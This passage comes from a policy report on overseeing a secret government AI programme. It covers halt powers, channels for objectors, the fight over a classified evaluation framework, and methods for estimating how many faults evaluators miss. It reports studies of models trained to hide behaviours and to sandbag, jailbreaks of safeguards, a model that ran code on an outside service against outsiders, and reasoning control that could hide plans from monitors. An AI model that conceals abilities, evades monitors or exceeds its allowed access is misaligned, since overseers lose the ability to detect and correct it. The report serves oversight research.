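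The biggest difficulty is that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for a model much more advanced than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes this and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. If the project's leaders believed China was close behind, they would press the board to accept a weaker case or ask Congress to remove the board's veto. The board would still be useful, because the leaders would have to argue for taking the risk instead of letting it go unnoticed.

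### Stopping between checkpoints

A fault may become urgent long before the next vote. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting any member of the technical staff halt a training run through a designated contact. The contact would not interact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who stopped the run might have to justify the decision to the project's compliance and risk teams within an hour. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would have the final say.

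A spy or a disgruntled employee could abuse this power, so Hastings-Woodhouse also considers letting staff only request a pause, with a quick review. But short false alarms would cause little delay, since three six-hour pauses would lengthen a 90-day training run by less than 1%. Stopping a finished model that officials used every day would be harder. Cleared evaluators might therefore find the power to suspend one task, such as approving software for government networks, more useful than the power to switch off the model.

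Some disagreements need a careful hearing instead of an emergency stop. For these, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends channels that require someone to resolve an objection over channels that only pass it on to leaders. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews technical objections, and the employee can appeal. An AI project could keep an objector's name secret by letting a surrogate speak for them, but in a small compartment, colleagues might guess who it was from the facts alone.

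Legal protection for such objectors is uncertain. The law protects government contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but it can be hard to show that an AI risk is specific before it causes harm. One proposal that Hastings-Woodhouse cites would protect people who reasonably believe their disclosure makes a catastrophe less likely.

An inspector general could investigate if the ordinary channels failed. Inspectors general can demand records and issue subpoenas, although most would need to hire AI specialists. They are also slow. The transport department's inspector general took about six months to report on the airport red team, and the special counsel wrote to the president seven months later. A witness who Dzakovic said could support one of the allegations declined even an anonymous interview, citing fear of retaliation.

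The inspector general's post can also lack a permanent holder. In spring 2026, an assistant inspector general was doing the job at the Energy Department, according to its Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026).

For warnings that cannot wait, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, the US government's system for sending urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time these messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. According to the latest detailed account, from 1979, only the NSA could transmit a message to its final destination. If the NSA used the secret model, evaluators would need a route that bypassed the agency.

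A programme that would not accept a board with binding powers could still require officials to respond to findings. After evaluators reported a serious fault, a named official might have five working days to fix it, restrict the model, or sign a decision to carry on. If the official did nothing in that time, the affected use of the model would stop automatically. A signed decision to carry on would go to cleared members of at least two congressional committees, in case one was too friendly to the programme. Leaders could overrule a weak finding within minutes if an operation depended on the model, but they would have to sign that decision.

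### What outsiders have learned about the government's tests

The partly classified testing scheme for private companies' models suggests how little the public might learn about tests inside a secret programme. The White House says it finished the framework for reviewing advanced models on 1 August 2026, but did not publish it. In September the editor of Tech Policy Press (2026) told a court what could be learned from press reports and official statements: a classified benchmark identifies the covered models, and federal agencies review them before release. Both points were already public in the June executive order.

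On 7 August, the non-profit group Protect Democracy (2026) asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework, the participants' names, the terms they had accepted and the legal authority for the arrangements. It argued that the records would lose much of their value within weeks. Congress might have to decide by 30 September whether to renew legal protections that the government said a related programme, GOLD EAGLE, needed.

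The group sued on 1 September. By mid-September, the White House science office had released 132 almost entirely redacted pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, took part in the discussion. Protect Democracy's lawyer expected to agree on a timetable for further releases, but the framework was still not public in mid-October.

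Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) objects that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release models and which customers may use them, without legislation or outside oversight. The group fears that officials could reward friendly companies and punish others. It describes a broader government power than the executive order does, since the order rules out compulsory licensing. Outsiders cannot tell whether the practice matches the order without seeing the framework. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican like the president, also wants openness and has asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing its findings.

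The White House has defended keeping parts of the evaluation secret, according to TechRadar. There is a good case for withholding the tests themselves. Criminals could use a published list of the attacks a model completed to choose which model to use against which target. Developers could also train a model on the published questions, or make it score just below the threshold, so the results would mean less.

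That case does not extend to the scheme's legal basis or the rules for choosing trusted partners. A criminal would gain nothing from knowing which law allows a review. TechRadar reports that Protect Democracy asked the court to stop agencies withholding unclassified records, so the government could comply and still protect the benchmark. The case for withholding companies' names is stronger, because the names could show rivals and investors that a powerful model was nearly ready. The government could publish them after each release.

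### What an unclassified summary could say

The law lets the Safety Board issue unclassified reports on secret work, and the special counsel published a detailed account of the airport red team while withholding sensitive parts of Loy's reply. Evaluators of a secret AI model could publish similar reports every three months if the government admitted that the programme existed. The figures below are invented.

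| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Who tested the model | 24 people from three named organisations |
| How long they had | Two months, 6,000 hours in total |
| What they could use | All 24 questioned the model with and without safeguards; four read training records |
| Requests for further access | 60 made, three refused |
| Serious findings | 14 |
| Fixed, according to the programme | Nine |
| Fixed, according to evaluators who retested | Six |
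| Past the deadline for a reply | Two |

None of these numbers would help someone attack a power grid or copy the model. But a member of Congress could use them to ask why the programme had refused three requests, or why it claimed to have fixed 64% of the serious faults when the evaluators could confirm only 43%. The next summary would show whether the two late replies had arrived.

If a public summary sorted findings by subject and listed one unresolved biological fault, a foreign intelligence service would know where to look. A sudden rise in the total might also reveal that a new model had arrived. Evaluators could reduce both risks by publishing only totals and waiting a few months, although the wait would delay any public pressure.

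Managers could improve the figures without improving the model, by combining five faults into one or calling a serious fault minor. The evaluators should therefore decide how to count faults, and they should write the summary themselves. An official could remove classified material, but the summary should state how many passages the official cut.

A summary like this might have exposed the FAA's neglect without helping terrorists. In 1996, the agency could safely have published how many serious weaknesses its red team had reported that year across all airports, and how many of them anyone had gone back to check. Announcing that screeners at Frankfurt had missed all 31 fake bombs would have told terrorists which airport to attack.

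## Measuring whether the substitute matches public scrutiny

Nobody has a complete list of the faults in a frontier model, so a cleared team that reports 14 serious faults might have found nearly all of them, or one in ten. The FAA's red team, by contrast, knew how many fake bombs the screeners at Frankfurt had missed because it had hidden the bombs itself.

An organiser can estimate the team's miss rate in four practical ways: planting faults, comparing two separate teams, waiting until the public has tested the same model, or releasing a weaker model for both the team and the public to test. Each method can mislead, and most of the errors make the team look better than it is.

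### Planted faults

Engineers plant a fault by training a copy of the model to behave badly in a particular way, then give the copy to evaluators without saying what they changed. A team that finds 35 of 50 planted faults has a miss rate of 30%. With only 50 faults, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 43%. Estimating it to within five percentage points would take more than 300 faults.

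In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models for this purpose from a downloadable Meta model. They gave each one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, then trained it not to admit this. An AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded if any guess was right.

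With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue. Tools that examined the target's internal activity did worse, and one meant to make the target more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%. A secret programme therefore has to measure whether deeper access lowers its evaluators' miss rate.

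The result also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time against the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, and 22.2% against the hardest group, which had learned it from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. A programme could therefore report a miss rate of 49% or 78% for the same evaluators, depending on which of these methods it chose.

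An average can also hide which faults a team misses. When the agent could read summaries from an automated auditing tool called Petri, it spotted excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them, but it spotted a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60. An organiser should report the miss rate separately for each kind of fault.

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that planting a fault through narrow training changes a small part of a model, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that emerges gradually from ordinary training. The evaluators also know there is a fault to find. In *AuditBench*, the agent reliably identified planted flattery just by chatting, whereas OpenAI's expert testers failed to identify the sycophancy in GPT-4o. The two cases differ in many ways, but only the agent knew that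 its target had a hidden behaviour.

A bigger limitation is that the test can't include faults nobody has imagined, which are the ones public use is best at exposing. A programme could partly get round this by recreating a bad training process instead of planting a particular fault. For example, it could reward a copy of the model for users' thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI suspected of contributing to the sycophancy, and see whether the evaluators noticed whatever emerged.

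### A blind audit in Britain

Evaluators should also receive some models with no planted fault, so that a team can't succeed by reporting a fault in every model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind, which Britain's AISI ran with two partners. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. A red team prepared five models, two of which did worse on some tests than they could have. The other three did not sandbag, though the red team could give them harmless oddities to confuse the evaluators.

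A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged the three models that weren't sandbagging, so it classified only one of the five correctly. In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

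Retraining was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct worked example brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models. But retraining sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been. Evaluators who only want to know how dangerous a secret model is could still use this method if the programme lets them retrain a copy.

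The experiment is too small to estimate a miss rate, as Taylor and colleagues say. Finding one of two planted faults is consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 1% to 99%. Planted faults are also not always easier to catch than accidental ones. These sandbaggers may have been harder to catch than a model that learned to sandbag by accident, because the red team was trying to fool the evaluators.

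### What two teams find in common

Two teams can estimate how many natural faults remain, without anyone planting any. Suppose one team finds 40 faults, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The larger team found 20 of the smaller team's 30 faults, or two thirds. If it is equally good at finding all faults, its 40 must be about two thirds of the total. The total is therefore 60:

40 × 30 / 20 = 60

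The two teams found 50 different faults between them (40 + 30 − 20), so about ten remain. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the number remaining could be anywhere from zero to about 20 because of chance.

Ecologists call this capture-recapture and use it to count animals. Software engineers also use it to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces that use to work by Eick and colleagues, who treated each inspector's findings as one capture. A common variant adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. It gives 59.5 here, and it still produces an estimate if the lists have nothing in common. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies capture-recapture to the behaviour of AI agents, though only with synthetic data.

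The main danger is that the teams share blind spots. Suppose the model has 120 faults, and both teams consist of security specialists who would never notice 60 of them. Of the other 60, one team finds two thirds and the other finds half. Their lists contain 40 and 30 faults, with 20 in common, as before, so the estimate is again 60. That implies ten faults are still undiscovered, when there are actually 70.

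If the same two teams had found faults independently across all 120, one finding 40 (a third) and the other 30 (a quarter), they would have had only ten in common (120 × 1/3 × 1/4). The formula would then have given the right answer, 40 × 30 / 10 = 120. The shared blind spots doubled the overlap to 20 and so halved the estimate to 60. The same correlation made 200 similar evaluators much more likely to miss a fault than 200 independent ones.

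Other mistakes push the estimate up. If one team concentrates on hacking and the other on biology, they will have few findings in common even if each has found nearly everything in its own subject. Reviewers may also miss matches because the teams describe the same fault differently. If they missed four of the 20 matches, the estimate would rise to 75 (40 × 30 / 16), and the number of faults apparently remaining would rise from ten to 21. Faults in AI models are hard to match, because "flatters the user" and "endorses bad plans" could be one fault or two.

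A programme with one large team can make a similar estimate from how many of its members found each fault. Suppose 20 faults were each found by only one person, and another ten by exactly two. A 1984 formula by the statistician Anne Chao squares the 20 and divides by twice the ten, which suggests that at least 20 more faults remain undiscovered. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which uses Chao's method to estimate what its own searches have not yet reached, notes that the estimate tends to be too low and covers only what the same sampling process could eventually find.

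The two teams should therefore have very different backgrounds but the same task, and should not talk until both have handed in their lists. An organiser can then treat the estimate as a rough minimum. A high estimate is a good reason to continue testing, but testing shouldn't stop just because the estimate is low.

### Reports after the release of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

A more direct test is to compare what government testers found before a model's release with what everyone else found afterwards. The US government reviewed two important models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, in the summer of 2026. Both came out before 1 August, the deadline Executive Order 14409 set for the new testing framework, so they are evidence of how the earlier arrangements worked, not the full scheme.

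Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. In the preceding weeks, according to Anthropic, the US government, AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Amazon researchers then found a way past some of the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. After learning of their report, the government imposed export controls on 12 June.

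Whether this was a serious fault is open to dispute. Anthropic called it minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. Anthropic also says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The officials who ordered the restrictions evidently took the report more seriously.

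Nobody outside the government can tell whether government testers already knew of the technique. The abrupt order suggests that the officials who issued it had not known, but they may not have seen all of the testers' records. The order also interrupted public testing for about 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

GPT-5.6 followed on 9 July. The government had worked closely with OpenAI before the launch, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Britain's AISI found universal jailbreaks of the model's hacking safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

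AISI had help a real attacker would not have, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and live feedback from its filters. Its findings still complicate the scoring, because if a member of the public found a new universal jailbreak in August, AISI could fairly say it had predicted the type of fault, though not the particular method.

The cybersecurity section of the GPT-5.6 card has results from AISI and a private company, Irregular, but none from CAISI. OpenAI's card for the previous model, GPT-5.5, had a separate section on CAISI's evaluation. CAISI may well have tested GPT-5.6 too, but nobody can compare unpublished findings with later reports.

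| Fault | Who reported it | Did AISI know before release? | Did US testers know before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way past some of Fable 5's safeguards | Amazon researchers, June | Not public | Not public |
| Mythos 5's attack on a real software project | AISI, after release | No public sign that it did | Not public |
| Universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 | AISI, before release | Yes | Not public |
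| GPT-5.6's two actions against outsiders in AISI's July test | AISI, after release | Partly | Not public |

Mythos 5 is in the table because it has the same underlying model as Fable 5, with fewer safeguards. The last row is marked "partly" because AISI had seen a milder version of the behaviour before the release. GPT-5.6 had responded to an impossible task by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert at AISI.

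No row of the last column can be answered because of secrecy, so the American testers' miss rate on these models is unknown. The British record suggests that a well-equipped government team can find serious jailbreaks before the public does. It also shows that the team can keep finding important faults after a release.

### Sealed lists

The government could allow this comparison without publishing its findings. Before each release, its testers would give GAO a sealed, dated list of every fault they had found, so that they could not later claim to have known about others. A year later, cleared auditors would compare the list with public reports and publish only the totals. The developer would keep a frozen copy of the released version so that the auditors could check disputed reports. Charnock and colleagues similarly recommend continued access to old versions so that others can repeat an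 evaluation.

Suppose the public reports 15 serious faults during the year, and nine are on the list. The testers missed six, or 40%. But they may also have found 18 others that the developer fixed before launch. Counting those, the testers missed six of 33, or 18%. The auditors should publish both figures, because 40% is unfair to testers whose advice the developer followed, while 18% is too generous as a comparison with the public. It assumes that the faults absent from the public version included none that the testers missed and outsiders would have found.

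Common faults are easier to compare because their frequency can be forecast. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allowed this, had the unreleased GPT-5.6 write the final reply, and counted the faulty replies. When OpenAI checked the method on GPT-5.5, the forecasts for banned content typically differed from the real rates by a factor of about 1.2. One forecast for GPT-5.6 was that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break OpenAI's harassment policy. At that rate, a team that sent only 10,000 similar requests would have a 42% chance of seeing no harassment violation.

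A secret programme could use this method by replaying conversations from a commercial product in-house. Its evaluators would get some of the unplanned variety of public use without giving the public access to the model. But the people in those conversations could not react to the new replies, so the evaluators would learn little about faults that build up over weeks. Automatic graders might also miss kinds of fault that their instructions don't describe.

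Any release of a secret model might come years after officials had stopped using it. The public could not examine Skipjack until five years after its panel's verdict. By then, outsiders might have little interest in an obsolete model, or they might use much better tools and find faults that nobody could have found at the time. The results could improve the next team, but too late to protect anyone from the model they examined.

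### Releasing a sister model

The programme could get an answer sooner by releasing an older or smaller model from the same family. The cleared team would test it first and seal its list of faults. The programme would then fix only the faults too dangerous to leave in and release the model to the public.

Suppose the team lists 30 serious faults that are still present at release, the public reports 40 over the next six months, and 18 appear on both lists. The team missed 22 of the public's 40 faults, or 55%, while the public missed 12 of the team's 30, or 40%. This is the most direct way to compare the two groups on a model the programme built. If most of the 22 involved one neglected subject, such as flattery or bad legal advice, the organiser would also know what expertise to recruit next.

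Releasing the model could let rivals learn about the programme's methods, especially if they could download its weights. They would learn much less from an older model offered through an API once better commercial models were available. The programme could also avoid the risk by lending its evaluators to CAISI to test a commercial model before release, although that model would have come from a different training process.

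Results from a sister model may not carry over to the stronger one. GPT-5.6 came in several sizes, including the flagship Sol and the smaller Terra. OpenAI tested whether they could follow instructions about their own written reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. A model that is good at this might also be able to hide its plans from a monitor. Sol succeeded in 1.3% of reasoning passages about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) long, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Terra did about as poorly as earlier models, so someone who tested only Terra would have missed the change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale."

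Two versions of the same underlying model can give very different results. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performs about as well on hacking tasks as the older Claude Opus 4.8, because its safeguards pass such requests to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, which lacks those safeguards, scores far higher. A public test of Fable 5 could therefore show how well the safeguards work, but very little about how dangerous Mythos 5 would be to a network. Later versions can also have new faults. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

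The sister test is better at revealing a team's weaknesses than at proving its competence. Evaluators who missed sycophancy in the smaller model because nobody thought to test for it would probably miss it in the larger one too. But even if they found every fault in the smaller model, they could still miss a deception that only the larger one was capable of.

### What can be scored

These methods can fully measure only one of the four functions of public access, finding faults. An organiser can partly test the others, for example by putting a false figure into a copy of the programme's safety report to see whether the evaluators notice, or by timing how long managers take to fix a planted fault. But nobody can count the research questions the cleared team never thought of, because there is no list of what outsiders would have asked about a secret model.

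| Method | Finding faults | Checking claims | Uncommissioned research | Pressure to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | Yes, for the kinds planted | Partly, with planted errors in reports | No | Partly, by timing fixes |
| Two teams | Yes, as a rough minimum of what remains | Partly, by comparing their verdicts | No | No |
| Later release | Yes, if testers sealed a list | Partly, by rechecking old claims | Partly, by noting what outsiders study | No, because it comes too late |
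| Sister model | Yes, for the sister only | Partly, for the sister only | Partly, for the sister only | Partly, by comparing fixes before and after release |
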